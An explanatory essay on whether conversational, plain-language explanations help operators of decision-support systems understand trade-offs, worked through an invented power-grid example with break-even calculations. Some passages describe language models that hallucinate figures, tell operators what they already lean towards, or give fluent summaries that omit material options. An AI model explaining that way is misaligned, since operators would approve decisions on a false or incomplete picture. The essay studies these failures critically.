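# How well explanations in plain language help operators understand the trade-offs behind AI recommendations

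## The trade-offs behind a recommendation and the questions operators ask

A decision-support system is software that calculates options or predictions and proposes an action, but leaves the decision to a person. Grid companies, railways, hospitals and factories use such systems. The operator runs the system, receives its recommendation and is responsible for the decision. Most recommendations involve a trade-off, such as accepting a higher risk for a lower cost. Researchers have begun to add conversational interfaces that let operators question a recommendation in plain language, but there is disagreement among researchers about how much the answers help operators understand the trade-offs.

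Power grid operators, for example, must keep the flow on each line within its limit, because one overloaded line can set off failures that end in a blackout. They can reconnect lines to reroute power, change what some plants produce, trim consumption by a few percent or draw on batteries. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes highly trained engineers who mostly look for solutions by hand, test them in a simulator and rely on experience to know which ones to try. Wind and solar power make that experience less reliable because they create flow patterns the operators have not seen before. Rearranging the network more often, perhaps every hour or every 15 minutes, would help, but nobody can compare thousands of possible arrangements in that time, as *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*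 (2026) points out.

GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a working control room, suggests plans to operators up to 24 hours ahead for relieving overloaded lines. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), the plans differ in how they balance grid security against the complexity of the plan. The operator chooses which plan, if any, to carry out.

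Grid companies seem to want operators to keep making the decisions. Aftab Khan, chief strategy officer of PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, ruled out autonomous operation in October 2026 and wrote that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever" (Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). That discretion is of little use unless operators have some understanding of what the software did. In the same month, an expert told the trade publication Utility Dive that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why (Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*).

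A language layer is the conversational part of a system that turns an operator's question into a calculation and the result into words. In GridMind, for example, a research system from Argonne National Laboratory (Jin and Kim, 2025), language models handle the conversation and call conventional engineering solvers for the numbers. Other designs give the language model a larger role. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026), the model itself proposes the switching actions, in a restricted format that ordinary grid software can check before anyone carries them out.

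### A grid example with two options

The following case is invented, with round numbers. Forecasts put a transmission line close to its limit tomorrow afternoon. Option A is to pay a power plant to change its output. It costs €40,000 and leaves a 1% chance of an overload. Option B is to switch some connections at a substation, which costs €2,000 and leaves a 6% chance. An overload would cost €500,000. The system adds to each option's price the probability of an overload times its cost, and gets the expected cost:

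- A: €40,000 + 0.01 × €500,000 = €45,000
- B: €2,000 + 0.06 × €500,000 = €32,000

It recommends B.

A trade-off is what one must give up on one objective to gain on another. Choosing B over A saves €38,000 but gives up five percentage points of safety. Both options are Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. An option C that costs €45,000 and leaves a 2% chance of an overload would be both more expensive and less safe than A, so A would be the better choice whichever objective the operator cares about. Choosing between A and B, however, requires somebody to decide how much safety is worth.

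The software does that job with weights, which set how much each objective counts when the system picks an option. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) uses the common form, in which the planner minimises a weighted sum of costs, Σ kᵢ × QAᵢ. Each QAᵢ is a quantity such as travel time or expected collisions, and each kᵢ is its weight. In the grid example, a euro spent now has weight 1, and a percentage point of overload risk has a weight of €5,000 (1% of €500,000). The five points between A and B are therefore worth €25,000, which is less than the extra €38,000 that A costs. A is the better choice only if avoiding each point of risk is worth more than €7,600 (€38,000 / 5), but the recommendation doesn't include that figure.

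How secure is the recommendation? Let L be the cost of an overload. The two options tie when

€40,000 + 0.01 × L = €2,000 + 0.06 × L,

which gives L = €760,000. If an overload costs more than that, A is the better choice. Or keep the €500,000 and let B's risk vary. B then reaches A's €45,000 when its risk is 8.6%, and above that A wins again. A would also win if its price fell below €27,000. Making A safer, on the other hand, would not help it at all, because even with no risk left it would cost €40,000.

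Each break-even point assumes that everything else stays the same. If an overload costs €600,000 and B's risk is 8%, neither figure crosses its own threshold, but A now comes to €46,000 and B to €50,000, which reverses the choice. An operator who has memorized both thresholds could still miss this.

Operators also need different kinds of knowledge to judge the thresholds. The 6% is a prediction, and an operator who has seen the forecasts go wrong on windy days may doubt it. The €500,000 is partly a judgement about harm. An operator who knows that a hospital depends on the line may put the figure well above €760,000, and would then be right to refuse B even if the software has made no error.

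An operator understands the trade-off, then, when they know what B gives up, what the choice depends on and when it would change. Similarly, Sukkerd and colleagues hold that a user understands a planner's decision when they can tell whether it is the best available option given their own preferences. Researchers can turn this standard into a test with right and wrong answers, which they cannot do with a rating of how clear an explanation felt.

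In plain language, the recommendation might read "B is much cheaper, with slightly more risk." That wording is defensible, since B costs a twentieth of what A costs and five percentage points may pass for slight. But an overload is six times as likely under B, so the operator should expect six overloads over a hundred such afternoons instead of one. The sentence also omits the €500,000 assumed for each overload. An operator who values an overload at €1 million will probably accept B, although on that figure A is the better choice by €12,000.

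The difficulty of explaining decision-theoretic advice (advice that weighs the probability and value of each outcome) in words predates language models. Klein proposed a system that would justify choices among weighted objectives (*Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, 1987). Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan built a program that justified medical decisions in English and deliberately left out all probabilities and utility values (*A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, 1988). Klein and Shortliffe followed with *A Framework for Explaining Decision-Theoretic Advice* (1994).

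A hypothetical dialogue in Klein's proposal shows how an accurate explanation can omit an important trade-off. A computer operator has a print queue that is nearly full, and the system recommends moving a large file to disk. When the operator types WHY, the system replies that disk beats expensive printing "primarily because" it costs less in materials and clears the queue sooner. Both reasons are correct, but the largest difference between the two plans counts against the recommendation. The user waits an extra 32.1 minutes for the output with disk and zero with expensive printing. The reply omits this by design, since Klein meant WHY to collect only supporting evidence and left the trade-offs to a separate command, WHY NOT. The WHY NOT reply, however, describes punched cards as "slightly better" than disk on waiting time, when the figures are 15 minutes and 32.1. The operator can get those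 figures by asking for detail, but must first suspect that "slightly" refers to a twofold difference.

### What operators ask

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 participants videos of three planning scenarios and collected their 168 questions about the plans. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, six were "what" and five were "how". The researchers classed about 90% of all the questions as contrastive, meaning they had the form "why A rather than B?". A contrastive explanation answers such a question by giving the reason the system chose one option instead of a named alternative.

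The 90% figure needs careful interpretation because the largest group, 75 questions, were about why an action was in the plan "rather than not being used", which is only a weak contrast. Just 35 compared one action with another in the same situation. People also often leave the alternative unstated. Krarup and colleagues retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when asked why he robbed banks, said that was where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks and not something else, but his questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all. Similarly, an operator who asks "Why B?" may be comparing B with A or with doing nothing, and those comparisons call for different answers.

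A second set of questions comes from people closer to the job. For *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at a manufacturing company who were going to use a planning system, and identified six types of question from the interviews. Two apply when no plan can meet all the goals: "why is that?" and "how can I make it work?" The other four apply when a plan exists but leaves out something the user wants: "why not this?", "what if I insist on it?", "can I have it?" and "how could I get it?" "Can I have it?" implies "without giving anything up", because the company's own planners, in their sample answers, never considered dropping a goal they had already met. With "how could I get it?", the user is asking what they would have to give up. If a parent's plan for the afternoon includes a child's sports match and the parent asks how to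 find time to cook dinner, the answer is to cancel the match.

In the grid example the questions and their answers look like this:

| Question | In the operator's words | Answer from the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why B? | B has the lower expected cost, €32,000 against €45,000, if an overload costs €500,000. |
| Why not | Why not A? | A would cut the risk from 6% to 1%. That is worth €25,000 at the current weight, and it costs €38,000 more. |
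| What if | What if an overload costs €1 million? | A comes to €50,000 and B to €62,000, so A is better. |
| How | What would make A the better choice? | An overload cost above €760,000, a risk under B above 8.6%, or a price for A below €27,000. |
| Can | Can I get down to 1% for less than €40,000? | The figures for A and B do not settle this. The system has to search for other options. |

Only the "how" answer gives the operator the break-even points. A "why" answer can fully and correctly address the question without including them, and participants in the video study overwhelmingly asked "why" questions. They were looking at finished plans, while the manufacturing staff expected to change theirs, which may be why "what if" and "how" questions are so much more common in the second collection.

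Operators' questions also change with experience. Krarup and colleagues mention an automated drilling project in which users at first asked mainly about the planning model as a whole, to check that it was right. Once they trusted the model, they asked about individual actions and the alternatives to them. Some users who ask about an individual action are experts who think they know better than the planner, while others only want to see what else is possible.

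In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, lay users struggled to think of questions and kept to a narrow range, so the researchers added suggestions that users could click. In the main study, 66 lay participants put 1,679 questions to a language layer built on GPT-4.1-mini, and 61.7% of these were clicked suggestions. Designers therefore partly determine what people ask. GridOptions, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it, does not yet let operators enter their own plan and compare it with the recommended ones, though "why not mine?" is surely one of the first questions an experienced operator would ask.

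### From calculation to answer, and from answer to operator

The template Sukkerd and colleagues designed for answering "why not" questions gives the gain, the loss and the verdict. For the grid, it would read roughly, "I could cut the chance of an overload from 6% to 1% by choosing A instead, but this would cost €38,000 more. I decided against it because the reduction in risk is not worth the extra cost." This is far better than "slightly more risk", but an operator who wants to know at what price the reduction would be worth it has to ask again.

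An answer is faithful if it matches what the underlying system calculated and leaves out nothing material. By that definition, "much cheaper, with slightly more risk" is unfaithful because it omits material information, even though nothing in it is false. An answer is also unfaithful if the language layer misinterprets the question and compares B with doing nothing when the operator meant A. Evaluators can check faithfulness against the solver's output without involving an operator.

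Things can also go wrong when the operator interprets the answer. A reply that lists both expected costs and all three break-even points is faithful, but an operator with four alarms sounding may take from it only that the computer prefers B. Conversely, a veteran who knows the substation may hear "slightly more risk" and correctly think of a sixfold increase. The accuracy of an answer is therefore poor evidence that the operator understood it. Jin and Kim report that GridMind reached correct solutions on standard test grids with every language model they tried, but that result concerns only the calculation. To find out what an operator has understood, someone has to ask them about details such as the €760,000.

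## Four views of what explanations in words can do

Researchers disagree about how best to convey a figure like the €760,000 to operators. Some want operators to be able to ask for it in conversation. Others expect a well-phrased answer to convince operators that they understand the trade-off when they don't, or worry that a language model will get the figure wrong. Still others would show operators the evidence on several options instead of defending a single recommendation.

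### Operators should be able to ask

One argument for conversation is that users of dashboards, which present the same information on screens of charts, tables and controls, must already know which analysis answers their question. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*.

Choosing the right explanation method can take a lot of knowledge. In the loan-approval task from *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025; XAI is short for explainable AI), a user needs a method called SHAP to see which details of an application mattered most. They need another, MACE, to find the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a partial dependence plot to see how income affects creditworthiness in general. A loan officer could easily have all three questions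 without having heard of any of these methods.

Slack and colleagues' system, TalkToModel, makes that choice for the user. In a sample conversation about a model that predicts diabetes, the user asks what would happen to patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The user then asks how important body mass index is for this group, which two features matter more, and for which of these patients the model tends to be wrong. Each question depends on the previous answer, so the sequence would be hard to plan in advance.

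Asking can also help operators find out what they want. An operator may never have put a price on an overload and might not be able to name one. But on hearing that A becomes the better choice if an overload is priced above €760,000, they may think of the hospital on that line and realise at once that an overload would be worse than that. A system that only collects preferences at the start would miss preferences that operators discover this way.

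In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, Miller (2017) follows the psychologist Denis Hilton in treating explanation as a kind of conversation that aims to close a particular gap in the listener's knowledge. A good explainer therefore needs to know what the listener already knows. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants explained why a man called George had assaulted someone, and their explanations differed depending on whether the listener already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight.

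Irrelevant information can weaken the effect of relevant information. Other participants in the research Miller surveys predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, and their predictions became less extreme when they also received irrelevant facts about him. A screen with 40 indicators may similarly weaken the effect of the two that matter, whereas a reply to a specific question can leave out the other 38.

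The doctors, healthcare professionals and policymakers interviewed for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) strongly preferred interactive explanations, ideally in natural language, to one-off ones. This preference doesn't show whether such explanations would help them understand more.

The theory also supports dialogue more strongly than it supports the use of words. Miller notes that the same principles would apply if people asked a question by selecting something on a screen and got the answer as a picture. Dialogue also depends on operators having questions, and the lay users in the pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues struggled to think of them.

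### A fluent answer may persuade without informing

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. People who have it overestimate how well they understand something, and typically discover this only when they have to explain it. For example, most people would say they understand how a refrigerator works, but Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, expects silence or stammering when someone asks them to explain it step by step.

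*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated the effect. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They wrote detailed explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta). Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion.

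Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, argue that explanations of AI predictions can produce the same illusion. They list four causes from the psychological literature, and it is easy to see how each could affect a grid operator:

- People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. An operator who has just read three break-even points may be unable to reproduce any of them an hour later.
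- People who can name the parts of a system tend to think they know how it works. An operator who knows that the software "weighs cost against risk" may feel that they understand the trade-off without knowing how much weight each one gets.
- It is often unclear what a complete explanation would contain, so people don't notice that theirs is incomplete.
- Few people have much practice at explaining complicated things.

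The third of these suggests a partial remedy. If operators know that understanding a recommendation includes knowing what would reverse it, they can check their own understanding. The illusion is also weaker for facts, such as a break-even point, than for mechanisms.

Language models could make the problem worse. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on people who take personal problems to chatbots, describes how a model can turn a problem into an orderly story, with a neat chain of reasons and consequences and examples close to the user's own life, and tell it fluently and in a confident tone. Users who then feel the matter is clear are less likely to check it elsewhere. Easy access to answers may have a similar effect. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe they know things they could easily look up or ask an AI about. An operator who can ask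 for the break-even point at any time may feel they already know it.

Supporters of verbal explanation sometimes count its persuasiveness as an advantage. *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, by Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, cites research suggesting that narration in natural language makes explanations more credible and helps users approve of them. That is useful if the recommendation is right, but a persuasive explanation does harm if it makes option B easier to approve when the 6% forecast for B is badly off.

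*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that longer explanations may not help, because the extra material may simply make a system seem more trustworthy. The problem is not specific to words. An experiment by He and colleagues led them to conclude that the dashboard and the conversational interface had both worked as "persuasive technology". The illusion is therefore a reason to test what operators have understood, whatever the medium. It counts against conversation in particular only if fluent answers mislead people more than charts do.

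### Language should only report calculations

A language model can write just as fluently that A becomes the better choice above €670,000 as above €760,000, and an operator could not tell from the sentence which figure is right. Cano Cordoba (2026), in *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time*, considers language models promising as explainers because they can adapt to what a user needs, but risky because they tend to hallucinate (produce false content), avoid conflict and oversimplify.

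Avoiding conflict may be the hardest of these to notice in a control room. An operator who mentions leaning towards A might get an answer mostly about A's safety, while a colleague who leans towards B gets one mostly about the €38,000. Both would think the software had confirmed their judgement.

The proposed remedy is to have the language model interpret the question and a solver or another conventional program supply the content of the answer. In TalkToModel, the language model translates the user's question into a command in a small formal language, and a separate program carries it out. Sukkerd and colleagues' template for "why not" questions is stricter because the wording is also fixed and only the details change. GridMind gives the language model more freedom in its wording.

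This approach is attractive because people can check the answers. An engineer who doubts the €760,000 can run the same command again and compare. With a free-form answer, they would first have to work out what the answer meant. This approach also guards against explanations that sound right but do not reflect how the system reached its output. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes such explanations as dangerous because people form a faulty picture of the system from them and then trust the system too much.

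One objection is that fixed text is too rigid. Miller reports that Moore and Paris, who built an early system for explanatory dialogue, rejected ready-made schemas because a system using them could not recover from a misunderstanding. An operator who doesn't understand a template's sentence and asks again may get the same sentence, whereas a language model can try a different wording.

Another objection is that an answer can follow the rule that every statement must come from a calculation and still leave out something important, as the WHY reply in Klein's print-queue example did. Designers would also have to specify what an answer must include, such as the largest disadvantage of the recommended option.

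### Operators should get evidence on several options

Miller (2023) argued in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that decision-support systems should usually not make a recommendation and then defend it. Miller begins with two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you bring up, but never gives you an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster, though the names may have biased them towards Prudence.

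Miller thinks most explainable AI, including contrastive explanation, resembles Bluster. An answer to "why B rather than A?" gives the case for B and against A, but not the reasons A might be the right choice. It also only compares options with the recommended one. An operator with ten plans who has ruled out the recommended plan, perhaps because a crew is working at the substation involved, gets no help in choosing among the other nine.

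The alternative, which Miller calls evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option and explains the trade-offs between them. The system may narrow the options, but the person decides which to examine. In a sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the software reduces seven possible conditions to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

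In the grid example, an operator who proposed A might read: "In favour of A, the chance of an overload is 1%, against 6% for B. Against A, it costs €38,000 more. A has the lower expected cost if an overload costs more than €760,000." If the operator asked about B, the reply would give the same facts, with the lower cost in B's favour and the higher chance of an overload against it, and neither reply would include a verdict on which option is better.

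Miller expects this to work better for two main reasons. The first is that people who see a recommendation tend to fixate on it, and without one they have nothing to follow blindly. The second is that evaluative AI fits the way experts already make decisions. According to research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, experts use intuition to narrow down the options and then examine them one at a time, and good experts look for evidence against an option as well as for it. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then tried to refute it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better.

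Miller concedes that evaluative AI does not help determine how much the people affected would care about each outcome, so operators cannot use it to work out whether an overload costs €500,000 or €1 million. It does, however, make it harder to overlook that somebody has to decide this.

It also takes time. Miller recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) includes critical infrastructure among the suitable fields, but Miller's conditions fit an operator planning for tomorrow afternoon, not one with three minutes to respond to an alarm. Operators might also ignore the evidence, as others have ignored explanations. Miller acknowledges this risk, and participants in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) engaged with the evidence only superficially.

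### Where the views are compatible and where they part

One system can combine several of these ideas. Ermellino and colleagues designed a conversational version of evaluative AI and illustrated it with software that classifies job advertisements. In a conventional dialogue, the user asks why the software chose "data engineer" and then questions only that choice. In the evaluative version, the user asks how the advertisement could be classified, gets three possible occupations and asks about each in turn.

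The content here also comes from calculations. Separate programs score how much each feature of the advertisement supports or opposes a classification, on a scale from −1 to +1. Scores above a threshold *k* count as pros, scores below −*k* as cons, and the rest as neutral. Since the threshold is arbitrary, whoever sets it partly decides which drawbacks are material enough to tell the user about, even when the list of pros and cons is balanced.

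The illusion of explanatory depth could occur with any of these designs, because it concerns the person who receives the explanation. An operator could overestimate their understanding just as easily after reading a list of pros and cons. The views disagree instead about how accurate the answers are, what counts as understanding, whether conversation adds anything, whether words can convey uncertainty, and whether to show one recommendation or several options.

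The dispute about accuracy is over how much freedom a language model can have before its mistakes outweigh the benefits of its flexibility. It also matters whether errors or omissions are more harmful. Miller's survey includes a study of song recommendations by Kulesza and colleagues, who concluded that completeness was more important than correctness in explanations. That ranking may not apply in a control room, since a wrong reason for recommending a song does the listener little harm.

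Understanding could mean that operators feel they understand, that they can repeat what they heard, or that they can apply it to a new case. The philosopher Michael Scriven, whom Miller cites, argued that recalling facts is not enough and that a person should be able to answer new questions. An operator who can recite both thresholds from the grid example may still choose wrongly when both figures change at once. People who accept operators' ratings of their own understanding and people who insist on testing it with new questions can reach opposite conclusions about the same operator.

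A dashboard with a slider for the cost of an overload could show, without words, the recommendation switching from B to A at €760,000. Conversation would then have to offer something beyond what the slider shows, for instance by helping operators who would never have thought of moving it. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Uncertainty makes a trade-off harder to explain in words. Miller found in the research on everyday explanation that people get less out of probabilities than out of causes, and summed this up as "probabilities probably don't matter". An operator may find "strong wind could overload the line" more satisfying than "6%", but needs the 6% to weigh the risk against €38,000. Miller later suggested showing how uncertain the system is, to encourage healthy scepticism, but warned that giving a probability for each option could make people fixate on the most likely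 one.

Whether to show an operator one recommendation or several options depends on what the operator would do with the extra information. A single recommendation saves time and is often right. Evidence on several options may help the operator notice when the recommendation is wrong, if they have the time and inclination to read it.

Many of the experiments used lay participants, which raises a separate doubt about the evidence on all five points. Chromik and colleagues caution that physicians and risk managers may reason very differently from the educated lay users they studied. Miller points out that the research showing that people don't engage with explanations used general participants, for whom a poor decision had few consequences. An operator who would be held responsible for a blackout has better reasons to pay attention and more knowledge to help spot a bad answer.

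Expertise may not be enough, however. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in expert adults as well as novices. Miller describes expert board-game players who often engaged with neither an AI assistant's recommendations nor its explanations, and Chromik and colleagues cite a study in which even data scientists took visual explanations at face value. An operator who knows the grid well may still understand no better than a layperson how the software arrived at its figure of €500,000.

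## How a conversational system works out its answers

When an operator asks "Why not A?", software first turns the question into a calculation. A solver or another conventional program runs it, and a template or a language model puts the result into words. Systems differ in what they calculate and in how much they leave to the language model, so they can give different but correct answers to the same question.

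The differences are easier to see with one more option in the grid example. Option D changes the power plant's output by less than A does, so it is cheaper but less safe:

| Option | Price | Chance of an overload | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €40,000 | 1% | €45,000 |
| D | €24,000 | 4% | €44,000 |
| B | €2,000 | 6% | €32,000 |

B remains the recommendation. D is Pareto-optimal like the other two, since everything safer costs more and everything cheaper is riskier.

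### Comparing the recommendation with an alternative

Before software can fill in the "why not" template of Sukkerd and colleagues, it has to find an alternative worth mentioning. It looks for one for each objective in turn. For objective *i*, it sets a limit θᵢ that is somewhat better than what the recommended option achieves, and solves the problem again:

minimise Σ(j≠i) kⱼ × Cⱼ + kᵢ′ × Cᵢ, subject to QAᵢ ≤ θᵢ

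Here Cⱼ is objective *j* converted to a common scale and kⱼ is its usual weight. Objective *i*, the one being examined, gets a much smaller weight, kᵢ′, because the limit already guarantees an improvement on it. The result is a Pareto-optimal option that is better than the recommendation on objective *i* and, if the objectives conflict, worse on at least one other.

Suppose the software examines the overload risk and sets the limit at 5%. This rules out B, and D is the cheapest remaining option. The completed template reads: "I could cut the chance of an overload from 6% to 4% by choosing D instead. However, this would cost €22,000 more. I decided not to do that because the lower risk is not worth the extra cost." When the software examines price, it finds nothing cheaper than B, so the reply adds only that B's price is already the lowest possible.

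With a limit of 3%, the same procedure finds A instead of D. Each percentage point of safety costs €11,000 with D but only €7,600 with A. An operator who thinks an overload would cost €900,000 values each point at €9,000. If they hear only about D, they will turn it down and accept B, even though everything in the reply about D was true. But on their own figures A is the best option, with an expected total cost of €49,000, compared with €56,000 for B and €60,000 for D.

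Sukkerd and colleagues were concerned about a related problem, that a limit requiring only a tiny improvement may produce an alternative almost identical to the recommendation, from which the user learns little. They suggest requiring a larger improvement but making the limit soft, so that the solver can miss it but incurs a penalty that grows with the shortfall. In the grid example, a hard limit of 0.5% would produce no alternative, while a soft one could produce A. However, somebody has to tune the penalty, because if it were below about €7,600 per percentage point, the solver would return B.

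They also mention that the limit could come from the user's question. An operator who asks "Can I get below 3%?" has chosen the limit, so the comparison is much less arbitrary. This only works for operators who know what to ask for.

Standard methods for problems with such a limit can produce plans that leave some steps to chance. Choosing A with a probability of 20% and B otherwise would meet the 5% limit on average, for an average price of €9,600. That looks far better than D, but the operator is planning a single afternoon and would end up with either A or B. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore allow only plans without random steps, which are also simpler to describe.

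The template's wording depends on the kind of objective. In one example, a robot crosses a building and has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Travel time has a natural unit, and the template gives collisions as an expected number. Intrusiveness has no unit, and a score of 7 penalty points would mean nothing to a user, so the template gives the number of locations at each level, as in "non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2 locations". The complexity of a grid plan also lacks a natural unit, and an operator would presumably learn more from "two substations need a crew" than from a complexity score.

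No language model takes part in any of this, so the figures in the reply are always the planner's own.

### Finding which goals conflict

Weighted costs suit objectives that come in amounts. Users may also have goals that a plan either meets or misses, and more of them than any one plan can meet. Fouilhé and colleagues answer questions about such plans by calculating two kinds of set:

- A **minimal unsolvable subset** is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, although some plan can meet the rest if the user drops any one of them. It describes a conflict with nothing superfluous in it.
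- A **minimal correction set** is a set of goals that the user can drop to make all the remaining goals achievable, and that contains no goal the user could have kept.

The running example is a parent's afternoon with three goals: shopping, cooking dinner and taking the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both take place in the evening, and shopping conflicts with neither, so the only minimal unsolvable subset is {cooking, match}. Dropping either of these goals resolves the conflict, so the minimal correction sets are {cooking} and {match}.

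Every correction set must include at least one goal from each conflict. If shopping also clashed with the match, the correction sets would be {match} and {cooking, shopping}, so the family could give up either the match or both cooking and shopping. A minimal set is not necessarily the best choice. A parent who cares most about the match might rather give up the other two, and the software has no information about that preference.

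Suppose the current plan includes shopping and the match, and the parent asks why it leaves out cooking. The program takes each conflict made up of cooking and goals that the plan already meets, and removes cooking from it. This leaves {match}, which the program names as the obstacle. It uses the same result to answer "What if I insist on cooking?" and "Can I cook?" The sample answer to the first question is that the parent could no longer go to the match. The sample answer to the second is only "It is not possible," although the program has also worked out in this case that cooking would mean missing the match.

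Language models do the work on either side of this calculation. Fouilhé and colleagues give separate copies of GPT-4.1-mini different jobs:

- The **question suggester** looks at which goals the current plan meets and at the conversation so far, and offers one to three questions as buttons.
- The **question translator** turns a typed question into a question type and a list of goals. "Do I have the time to buy shoes" becomes "can" plus the goal of shopping. A broad question such as "Can I enforce more goals?" becomes a separate query for every goal that the user has not yet required.
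- The **explanation translator** turns the resulting sets into a reply. It receives both the conflicts and the correction sets, so that it can answer a "how" question that follows a "why" question.

Another component can translate new goals, such as never taking the children shopping, into formal logic. The researchers switched it off for their user study so that all participants would solve the same problem.

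Some replies don't involve a new calculation. The question translator answers some messages itself, including ones it cannot interpret, and passes follow-up questions straight to the explanation translator. For calculated answers only, the interface first shows the system's interpretation of the question, for example "Why is the goal **do music lesson** not satisfied?", so the user can spot a misreading before relying on the reply.

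The explanation translator also has to select what to leave out. The main task in the user study had 19 goals, which produced 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets. A simple template lists every set relevant to the question, and few people would read the whole list. The language model can pick out a few sets or summarise them, but it has no information about how much the user values each goal. Its instructions also include "Be nice, try to adapt to what the user wants". A short, friendly summary of 313 correction sets may well omit the one the user would have chosen.

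An operator could put the grid example in this form by setting two goals, a risk of at most 2% and a price of at most €30,000. No option meets both, so they form a conflict, and the operator has to drop one. But the system would give the same reply if the price limit were €39,000 or €3,000. The sets show which goals conflict but not by how much, so the operator would not learn that another €10,000 would pay for A.

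### Changing the problem and solving it again

Software can calculate how much a change would cost by altering the problem and running the solver again. Experts used to do this by hand. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes supply chains in which a planner who wonders about a decision asks a programme manager. The manager then asks a data scientist or an engineer, who may have to write new code and rerun the optimisation.

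The OptiGuide system uses a language model to write code for a solver. In one example, a coffee company has three suppliers and two roasteries, and a user asks what would happen, compared with the current plan, if the company prohibited shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2. The language model receives the question with sample questions and the code that answers them, and writes a line of code that forbids the shipment. A component called the safeguard checks the code and, if it finds a problem, either tries again or reports an error. The solver then finds the best plan under the new restriction, and the language model uses the output to write a reply comparing the costs of the two plans.

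Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *OptiChat*, use ready-made functions for most questions, so that the language model usually has to pick a function and fill in the details instead of writing code. OptiChat sorts questions about a solution into five types:

| Type | What OptiChat does | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | Finds the smallest change that makes an impossible problem solvable | Raise the first facility's maximum production by at least 50 units |
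| Retrieval | Looks up a value | Aircraft 4 and 7 fly the route |
| Sensitivity | Reads off the effect of a small change in a limit | Each lost order costs $86.30 in profit |
| What if | Changes the figures and solves again | The plant still meets demand with a 10% lower emission limit, at a lower profit |
| Why not | Adds the user's alternative as a requirement and solves again | Building a boiler or a furnace raises the cost from $0.673 million to $1.329 million |

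Only "why not" questions need new code, because a user can suggest any alternative. If the alternative is to use supplier 1, for instance, the language model adds the constraint x₁ = 1, where x₁ is 1 if the plan uses that supplier and 0 if it doesn't.

In the grid example, the answer to "Why not A?" would be that choosing A raises the expected cost from €32,000 to €45,000. This is correct, and an operator might find it convincing, but it doesn't show that the €13,000 difference is the extra €38,000 A costs to carry out minus the €25,000 of expected damage it avoids. The template from Sukkerd and colleagues would at least have kept price and risk separate.

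A diagnosing question would help the operator whose two limits ruled out every option. OptiChat adds slack variables, which allow the limits to be exceeded, and minimises the total excess. The operator could raise the budget by €10,000 and choose A, or relax the risk limit by two percentage points and choose D. If the program simply adds up the numbers, its suggestion depends on the units. With the budget in euros, 2 is less than 10,000, so it will suggest taking more risk. With the budget in millions of euros, 0.01 is less than 2, so it will suggest spending more. Chen and colleagues point out that designers could attach a weight to each change. Somebody would then have to decide how many euros a percentage point of risk is worth, which is the judgement the operator was trying to make.

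Sensitivity questions rely on a result from linear programming. The solver's output includes a value y for each limit b, and as long as the changes are small, the best achievable cost is

v(b) = yᵀb

so each y gives the change in cost per unit of the corresponding limit. This saves solving the problem again, but it doesn't work if the problem contains whole-number decisions, and choosing between A and B is a decision of that kind. In such cases OptiChat tells the user that it cannot do a sensitivity analysis and suggests asking about a specific change.

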